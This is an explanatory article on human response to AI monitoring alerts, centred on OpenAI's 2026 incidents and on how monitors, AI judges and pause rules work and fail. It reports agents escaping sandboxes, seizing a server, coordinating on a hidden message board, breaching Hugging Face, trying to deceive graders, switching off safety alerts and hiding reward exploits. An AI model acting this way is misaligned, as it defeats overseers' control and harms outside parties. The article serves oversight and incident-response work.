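# Human response to AI monitoring alerts: reversal, return to manual handling, and staffing

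## The steps between an alert and a response

Organisations increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems write and run code, sort cases, answer customers and make decisions with little human involvement. To catch errors and harmful behaviour, they use separate software to monitor these systems and raise an alert when something looks wrong. The alert usually changes nothing by itself, so someone has to receive it, work out whether the problem is real, and then stop the system, undo what it did or take over part of its work. These steps are the human response to AI monitoring alerts.

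### Monitors, AI judges and guardrails

A monitor is software that checks an AI system's inputs, reasoning, actions or outputs for signs of trouble. The simplest monitors are fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. Activation probes are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for patterns that suggest trouble, and they need little computing power. An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess another system's work against written criteria. Any of these monitors becomes a guardrail, or AI firewall, when engineers set it up to block or hold an action as well as report it.

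Large operators stack several monitors, mostly to save money. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the arrangement OpenAI published in October 2026. Probes screen the traffic first, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. An AI judge then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If the judge flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events, running code in an isolated environment if needed. Human responders come last. The savings can be large. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the traffic that the light check flagged.

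Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the system it assesses, or lean towards agreeing with it. Anthropic tries to limit this in Claude Code, its programming agent, by showing the judge the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, so a persuasive justification written by the agent cannot sway the verdict. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend that hospitals use AI judges for frequent, cheap screening and have humans review the flagged cases. They add that the judges need to be validated for each quality they assess.

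### Blocking, holding and flagging

When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody needs to respond quickly, because the action never happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such design. When the judge refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is attached, the software ends the process. Ending the process is the default action, which is what happens to the flagged activity when nobody answers.

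*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that guardrails that block actions generally stop single actions, and the agent can go on trying others at machine speed. In an example OpenAI gave in July 2026, one of its models spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded its work to the public code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI concluded that checks on individual actions are no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days.

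When a system holds an action, it waits until a person approves or rejects it. This delays any possible harm but creates idle time. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A hold also has to cover anything that depends on the held action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if the agent carries on with other work in the meantime, a rejection may arrive after the dependent effects have already occurred.

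With flagging afterwards, the action has already taken place and the clock is running before any alert exists. How often the monitor looks sets the first delay. For its most sensitive training runs and its internal coding agents, OpenAI runs the AI judge at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, and it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A person can then prevent the harm only if

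time to detect + time to reach a person + time to judge + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

The time an agent needs to do harm varies enormously. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and if the flag comes afterwards, the owner can only look for a backup. The break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took far longer. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The agents had needed more than 30 further hours to breach Hugging Face's systems. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI expanded the monitors after it knew of the attack, but it shows that a late flag can still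 leave a day or more to act.

### The response chain

Six steps lead from the first sign of trouble to the return to normal, and a failure at any one can make the others useless.

| Link | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor flags a case. | The monitor misses the case, or ranks it too low to raise an alert. |
| Delivery | The alert reaches its owner, the person or team obliged to answer it. | The alert lands in a log or mailbox that nobody watches. |
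| Acknowledgement | A person confirms that they have taken the alert on. | The person on call is asleep or busy, and no timer passes the alert to anyone else. |
| Judgement | A reviewer decides whether the alert is real and what to do. | The reviewer dismisses a real case, or cannot decide in time. |
| Action | Someone stops the system, undoes its actions, reverses its decisions or hands its work to people. | The reviewer lacks the authority or the technical means to intervene. |
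| Restoration | The organisation repairs the cause and returns the system to service. | The system restarts with the fault still in it. |

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. All three are known for an OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026. An agent in training, assigned to identify the author of a blog post, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after the review began. Nearly nine-tenths of the elapsed time therefore came after a person had started reviewing the alert, and a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

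OpenAI revised its intervention procedures as a result, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax. The company's review also found problems in earlier steps. The monitor had not assigned the expected severity to every other case in which agents reached outside services. Some alerts were also misread. When an agent failed to get the information it sought, the alert was taken to mean that the agent had failed to reach the outside service, although its requests had gone out.

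When detection fails, the response can be delayed by weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical-services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

The last two links depend on arrangements an organisation must make before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back actions or force manual operation, since otherwise they can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene. Kellogg and colleagues similarly argue that detecting a deterioration in a hospital's model is not enough unless somebody is accountable for finding the cause, and that the model is hard to take offline if staff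 have lost practice at the task.

### Approving beforehand and supervising

A person can be either "in the loop" or "on the loop" of an AI system. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* uses "human in the loop" broadly, for any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. A narrower definition from Flowable, a software vendor, is more useful here. In that definition, the process pauses while a person approves, rejects or amends the proposed action, and only an approved action runs. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in when something is wrong. That person is responsible for the whole stream of decisions, rather than for one specific decision as an approver is.

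Requiring approval beforehand can prevent harm, but only if people read what they approve. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before most commands, and they approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reading them. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study itself, the result supported a product change it wanted to make, and people may take more care with their own code than with a test project, but the gap is very wide. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the judge the default on most individual and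 team plans, which moves the user from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, supervising. The user returns to approving each action only when the judge has refused too many.

A different weakness of supervision is that people do not watch. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely observed their agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They assigned small tasks and inspected the results at the end. That may be sensible for small tasks, but on long ones it means a supervisor will intervene midway only if an alert prompts them to. On-the-loop oversight is therefore roughly as good as the alerts and the steps that lead from an alert to a response.

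Many organisations will need both positions. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or directed outside the organisation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a human checkpoint belongs where intervention can still change the outcome, because one after an irreversible deployment can only document it.

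### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 200,000 agent sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. Its monitor flags 80% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | about 200 | about 199,780 | 199,980 |
| Total | about 216 | about 199,784 | 200,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 200 of 199,980, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 16 of 216, or 7.4%. The company receives 9 alerts an hour around the clock, most of them false. The number of reviewers it needs depends on how long each alert takes to judge, and reviewers become less attentive after a long run of false alerts.

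A monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions sounds as though it should do better. The trouble lies in the numbers it works on. There are 9,999 harmless sessions for every harmful one, so a tiny error rate on the large group outweighs a high success rate on the small one. If *p* is the share of sessions that are harmful, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

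With *p* at 0.0001, precision is 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.00100), or 7.4%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 9.1%, with 20 real alerts among 220. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would leave 20 false alerts a day and raise precision to 44%. Precision would also rise to 44% if the monitor stayed the same and harm became ten times as common, which is why a monitor that performs well in a test full of planted attacks can have much lower precision in ordinary use.

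The example's figures are realistic in scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly one to two transcripts per thousand on its most-used internal platform, and the imaginary company's monitor flags 1.08. The judge in Claude Code has a somewhat higher false-positive rate than the imaginary company's monitor, though Anthropic counts single actions rather than sessions. Its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which re-examines only the actions the first flagged, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. With a 0.4% false-positive rate, the imaginary company would get 800 false alerts a day, and precision would fall to 2%.

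*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for agents about to leak information. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls (single uses of a tool), 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. That precision is three times the example's, even though the false-positive rate was 50 times as high, so leaks must have been far more common in the test. At one harmful session in 10,000, a 5% false-positive rate would produce at most 20 real alerts for every 10,000 false ones. Because each test episode contained many calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag, and a company that halted a session at every flag would have halted most of them.

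Precision is easy to measure, since reviewers find out which alerts were false by judging them. Recall is harder, because nobody examined the missed cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling unflagged cases, and OpenAI passes a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through to the next layer. In the example, the 4 missed sessions are among some 199,784 unflagged ones. A 5% sample would contain one of them about every five days, and a person reading 500 unflagged sessions a day would find one about every 100 days. Published recall figures for rare harm therefore tend to rest on very few real cases or on artificial ones. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 real incidents, so each incident changes it by about two percentage points. The same judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

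## How AI laboratories answer alerts about their own agents

AI laboratories run the most capable agents before anyone else, often with some safeguards switched off so that staff can measure what a model can do. They therefore encounter serious alerts early. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are detailed enough for readers to follow individual alerts from the monitor to the decision, including several its staff received in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

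### Monitoring coding agents in March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its employees used. An AI judge, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning and the commands they ran. Most of the remainder came from local or custom set-ups. The judge rated each case's severity, and the more serious cases went to safety and security staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI counted about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Some agents had tried to upload files to the public internet, but the company had found no sabotage or scheming.

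The 30 minutes covers the time a case took to reach a reviewer and excludes the time the reviewer took to decide. As evidence of recall, OpenAI noted that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, along with other cases. This is an easy test to pass, because developers rarely watch their agents work and so mostly report what they happen to notice.

The bigger weakness was that the 99.9% covered only coding. OpenAI also runs agents in training and in evaluations (tests of a model's abilities). In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, states that monitors for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developers did not intend, were not running in the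 cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The first signs appeared in training runs in May 2026. The agents could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network, and they began leaving notes for one another on it. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and instances of the unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's report records no pause or escalation in response. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know the message board existed.

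The inaction was harmful because training continued. During this period, OpenAI trained the research model that later led the attack, while the message board and internet access were both available. The company concluded that training had reinforced the agents' habit of communicating through improvised channels. Repairing a server does not remove a habit that a model has learned in training.

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services, inside the research environment. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

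The tool detected the activity, and the people who received the alert correctly identified its source. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue. One likely explanation is that staff expected a test of hacking skill to set off security alerts, so tracing the alert to ExploitGym seemed to account for it. But the agents were attacking OpenAI's own server, which was not part of their assignment. They had gained administrator access to it the day before and kept using that access for another week.

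The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, kept its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the server software.

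The technical repair was fast, but responders treated the event as a compromised server. They had identified the message board eight days earlier, yet the incident response leaders did not know about it and did not see the significance of agents communicating with each other. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Its report does not identify who approved the restart.

The repair held for just under two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and that afternoon they used a different method to set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. The conditions that had led them to look for outside help had not changed. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among them.

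### The breach and the alert of 19 July

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

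The response did not begin until 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face breach had ended, when a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the system that controls access to OpenAI's research infrastructure. Agents were attacking that infrastructure. This attack had played no part in the breach, and without it there would have been no such alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, which connected the two investigations.

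From then on, OpenAI put large resources into the response. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board, and blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. It took until 23 July for staff to report that all work involving the family of research models had been shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Finding everything that ran these models took more than a week, even with the whole company mobilised.

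OpenAI was also more careful about restarting than it had been in early July, when evaluations resumed two days after responders discovered that agents controlled a server. This time, each type of work could resume only under its own restrictions and review, and OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations.

### Monitoring, judgement and escalation

Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI's auto-review tool uses an AI judge to check risky commands before an agent runs them. After the incident, OpenAI tried the tool on recorded activity, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Alerts from a judge that reads an agent's reasoning are also easier to interpret than alerts about a port sweep, which show only that something is searching the network. The agents in this incident often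 stated their intentions explicitly. For example, they wrote about trying to deceive the software that graded them.

However, more alerts would not have corrected the decision of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, because staff already had the relevant facts when they judged that the run could continue. A pause would have delayed the evaluation. Even if staff had stopped that run, the breach might still have happened, because OpenAI could have restarted after a narrow repair, as it did on 7 July.

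The lack of escalation was arguably the most damaging failure, because it meant nobody knew about all three incidents. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, the on-call staff found the message board in June, and responders found a captured server in July. Each incident could be mistaken for a local problem, but together they showed agents repeatedly coordinating and leaving their assigned environment over six weeks, which is a strong reason to examine the model before restarting it.

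OpenAI accepts part of this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. That fits the record, in which the alerts came from tools built to protect computer systems and the response centred on the server. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, assessed the models' behaviour, while OpenAI itself is reviewing how it handled the early signals.

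### The new rules for paging and pausing

OpenAI set out a new response protocol in the August report. Some of it was already operating, and some was still a plan.

| Step | Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The monitoring system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. | Operating |
| Paging | The most severe alerts page responders at any hour of the day. | Operating |
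| Power to stop | Responders who receive a page may end the experiment. | Operating |
| Pause when in doubt | If the teams cannot conclusively establish a false positive within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. | Operating |
| Automatic termination | If nobody answers a page within a short period, software ends the evaluation. | In development |
| Severity levels | A written scale sets out which behaviour requires escalation and what response each level calls for. | In development |
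| Decision rights | Written rules settle who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. | Planned |

The most important change is that on-call staff must pause an evaluation when they are in doubt about an alert. On 27 June they needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have to pause it unless they had proof that the alert was false, even if they were unsure or waiting for a colleague who knew more.

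How well this works depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert of 27 June was accurate, since agents were sweeping the network. But a reviewer could still call it false on the grounds that an evaluation had caused the activity, and let the run continue. The severity scale should make this harder. OpenAI says the behaviours it may cover include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. If the scale requires escalation for both, it would apply to what the internal team saw in May as well as to the June alert. The protocol also applies when an employee, rather than a monitor, notices the behaviour.

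A response that only just meets both limits takes an hour, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, plus the time to detect the behaviour and stop the system. That is far too long if an agent is deleting files, but it would have been fast enough in July. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running their first code on a Hugging Face server to controlling several of its clusters, and they had been on the internet for three days before that.

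If a page reaches nobody, for example because the responder is asleep, automatic termination stops OpenAI's evaluation by default instead of letting it continue uncontrolled. The planned decision rights fill a different gap, since they include the right to approve restarts.

For training runs, OpenAI plans severity thresholds that separate behaviour needing immediate containment from behaviour that staff can correct later in the run or before the next one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes how researchers also track how often flags occur during training and use the trend to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. A slow rise in misbehaviour can matter even if no single case would justify paging staff.

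### Layered review and the human response stage

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the probes, AI judge and investigative agent that an alert passes through before it reaches a person. For sensitive work, such as training runs and evaluations, a further automated stage compares the agent's own record with outside evidence, including network logs and information from previous incidents. The comparison with previous incidents is useful because, in the summer, nobody connected one warning with the next.

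An AI investigator then decides whether to alert a human responder. OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for cases that may need intervention, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. NDTV Profit reports that, where paging is switched on, high-priority security alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically while people investigate, so the agents are idle during the 30 minutes the August rule allows for a decision.

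This arrangement saves reviewers from reading many false alarms but moves part of the judgement from people to software. If an investigator wrongly dismisses a case or rates it too low, no person may see it. That risk is real, given that OpenAI's monitor had assigned some cases a lower severity than expected in September. Agents may also interfere with the alerts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system.

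OpenAI has closed much of the gap in its monitoring coverage. According to Diario TI, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model at the time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the monitoring covered all internal deployments in which models use tools. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

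Monitors run alongside training without delaying it. When one flags an agent's work, OpenAI leaves the agent's reward unchanged and keeps the work in the training data, because penalising flagged behaviour could teach models to hide it. The company has already seen agents exploit their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. The agent continues working during the investigation unless the alert automatically pauses it, so the speed of the human response matters more than it would with a guardrail that blocks actions.

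### How the system performed

In OpenAI's own replay of the July incident, the expanded monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published. OpenAI had already made a similar claim in its August report, that the monitors deployed by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

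Even if the replay's result is accepted, it shows only whether an alert would have arrived, not what people would have done with it. In the replay, tired on-call staff did not have to decide at night whether an evaluation of hacking skill was behaving normally, which is close to the judgement that failed on 27 June. A fairer test would mix recorded alerts with false ones, send them to responders without warning, and measure how many of the real alerts led to a pause.

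The replay may also count from a late starting point. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, a little over three days later. The replay's warning came "more than 30 hours" before the breach, which suggests that OpenAI counted from a later event, perhaps the agents' escape from the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. If so, the result does not show whether the monitors would have caught the internet access a day or two earlier.

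The incident of 20 September is better evidence, because it was real and came 25 days after OpenAI published its new rules. Detection and delivery worked well. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the agent reaching the internet, but the run then continued for about two and a half hours. Under the August protocol, the team should have paused the run after 30 minutes unless it had established that the alert was false. The alert was true, so the pause came roughly two hours late.

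OpenAI may have rated this alert below the severity that triggers a page, in which case the rule would not apply. But a scale that rated it that low would be badly set, because an agent in training reaching the internet from an isolated environment is very close to what happened in July.

An agent with unauthorised internet access kept running while the team investigated, which the 30-minute rule was supposed to limit. Business Today presented the quick review as a success because it let the team investigate during the training run, which would have been an advantage if the event had been harmless.

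Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, connected the case with calls by American lawmakers for AI "kill switches". The cause of the delay is less clear than its length, and the press claim that OpenAI's shutdown mechanism failed is unconfirmed. If responders took two hours to decide, OpenAI needs clearer decision rights and a stricter pause rule. If they decided quickly but the run did not stop, it needs a better shutdown mechanism.

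OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models after the incident, its second such pause in three months. The company resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

### A faster way to stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a later improvement, a central system announced on 9 November that can stop any model's output across the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. Once a person or a monitor cancels the permission, the job receives nothing more from the model. If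 Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission until it returns.

With Control Room, responders in July would not have had to hunt for every job that used the dangerous models, provided that each job was registered. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the instruction. If responders in September spent most of the two and a half hours deliberating, Control Room would have saved very little time. It saves the most time where a monitor is allowed to give the instruction itself. The Insider reports that this is now possible in the training of all OpenAI's most advanced models.

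False alerts remain a problem when stops are automatic, because each one interrupts legitimate research. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often Control Room has ended jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. If the number is high, researchers will press for looser thresholds.

### Who answers for customers' agents

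The round-the-clock response covers OpenAI's own work. When customers use a model, they are largely responsible for responding to alerts. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some external uses of its most capable models, but that version does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams.

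Anthropic's Claude Code similarly prompts the user when its judge has refused too many commands. Relying on customers makes sense because they know what their agents are supposed to be doing, and many would object to a laboratory's staff reading their conversations. But a company that has not arranged to receive the alerts, or has nobody to read them at night, gets much less protection than OpenAI gives its own research. Users also want the tasks they have just set to be finished, so they are less independent reviewers than a security team.

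### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can judge the rules more easily than the practice. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such cases, together with six reports on behaviour observed over the previous six months. Internally, a group of senior safety staff reviews OpenAI's safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security work. The errors of June and July became known only through disclosures of this kind, although OpenAI decides which cases qualify.

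Basic operating figures are harder to find. The August report does not give the number of people on call, the number of pages they receive, or the length of the "short period" after which software will end an unanswered evaluation. Anthropic publishes the share of internal transcripts that its monitors flag, which indicates the volume of alerts but not how quickly anyone answers them. Whether a 30-minute limit is realistic depends on these figures. A responder can spend the full half-hour on a page if it is the only one that night, but has just six minutes for each if ten arrive in an hour.

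## Making sure someone receives the alert

OpenAI's paging rules rely on a particular person receiving each serious alert and being able to stop the work. Many organisations have not arranged this. Their monitors send messages to a shared mailbox, display figures on a dashboard that nobody has to watch, or notify a team with no power over the system. Even when these monitors detect a problem, nobody is obliged to act on it.

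### Unread warnings at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a 45-minute software error cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes the warnings it had. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

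In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, leaving an old program called Power Peg on it. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and had since moved the function that detected when an order was complete. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling after the orders were complete.

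The first warning came at 8:01 am. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent 97 emails to a group of staff, each naming the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the loss. That is plausible, though an alert owner would have had 89 minutes before the opening to work out why a program abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

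Knight's dashboard was little better. When trading began, senior staff saw positions building up in an account used for trades the system could not match to an order. The dashboard raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so the person watching had to know it. It also ran late in heavy trading. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At that morning's average pace, the firm would have passed the limit in about a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it. Knight had automatic stops for some strategies of one trading group, but none for the order system.

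The firm also had no procedure for handling a serious incident. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt, they misjudged the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The mistake would have done little damage if they had disconnected the system from the market before looking for the fault. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

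Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, slightly more than it lost in an average minute of the incident. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Alerts without action at Target

The American retailer Target had a security team and modern detection software when thieves broke into its network in November 2013. The fullest public account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. It relies on press reports and outside experts, so some details come from unnamed sources.

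On 30 November the thieves installed software to carry stolen card data out of Target's network. A detection tool made by FireEye raised an urgent alert, and raised more when the thieves updated their software on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The Daily Dot, summarising an investigation by Businessweek, reports that such alerts went instantly to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis. The security team did not react. The thieves began moving data out on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, and continued for about two weeks. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Department of Justice contacted it. The thieves had taken details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

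The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff report suggests that the team may have mistaken it for another false positive if the tool raised alarms often. The public record does not establish whether an analyst examined the alert and dismissed it or nobody examined it. If nobody examined it, Target needed a timer that passed unanswered alerts to someone else. If an analyst dismissed it, Target needed better information in the alert or a second opinion.

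FireEye's software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. That choice was defensible, since a mistaken deletion could disable payment systems during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. But it meant that Target's only remaining protection was for someone to respond to the alerts, and nobody did.

### Responsibility split between departments

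Responsibility for AI agents is especially easy to divide. Engineers build an agent, a security team watches for intrusions, and a business department relies on the agent's work. If an agent that processes loan applications starts approving them without checking the documents, the security team may see no attack, the engineers may see software running normally, and the lending department may never receive the alert.

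A survey suggests that this confusion is common. The 2026 *Splunk State of Observability*, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, questioned 2,050 people working in IT operations and engineering. 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that a different team was responsible for it. Splunk, which commissioned the survey, sells monitoring software, and its owner, Cisco, published the results. The questions were about monitoring in general, so the figures do not show how many alerts went unanswered.

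The team that runs the system is the obvious choice to handle its alerts, because it understands the system and can usually stop it, but it also has the most to lose from a stop. One solution is to let the security or risk team pause the system on its own authority and leave the diagnosis to the operating team. If only the operating team can pause the system, a security team that receives an alert must first find someone with access.

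The problem is harder when an agent belongs to another company. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can no longer control the whole system once its agents work with those of suppliers or customers. A person who receives an alert about a supplier's agent may only be able to cut the connection. Someone at the supplier has to undo what the agent has done, so before the two companies connect their agents, they need to exchange emergency contacts and agree on who may stop what.

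### Building a delivery path

A delivery path starts with an owner for every kind of alert at every hour. The owner is usually a role filled by a rota, because a named employee eventually goes on holiday or leaves. The path also needs severity levels, which determine how the alert travels and how long the recipient has to answer. An imaginary company might use these rules for its customer-service agents:

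| Severity | Example | Channel | Time to acknowledge | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent enters a system outside its task | Page at any hour | 5 minutes | Page a second person, then a manager. Pause the agent after 15 minutes. |
| High | An agent issues refunds far above its usual amounts | Page at any hour | 30 minutes | Hold further refunds and page the team leader. |
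| Moderate | An agent keeps retrying a blocked command | Ticket assigned to a named person | One working day | Reassign the ticket to the team leader. The agent continues. |
| Low | An agent gives one oddly worded answer | Weekly summary | None | The agent continues. |

A severity scale is most useful when it specifies actions as well as labels. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, recommends that organisations define which behaviours by an AI agent count as incidents, for example network scanning and attempts to bypass controls. Any of these behaviours should trigger an action chosen in advance, such as isolating the agent until an investigation is complete.

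Acknowledging an alert does not solve the problem, so a serious alert needs a second timer for the decision, as in OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule. Without one, a responder can acknowledge a page, which stops it from reaching anyone else, and then fall back asleep.

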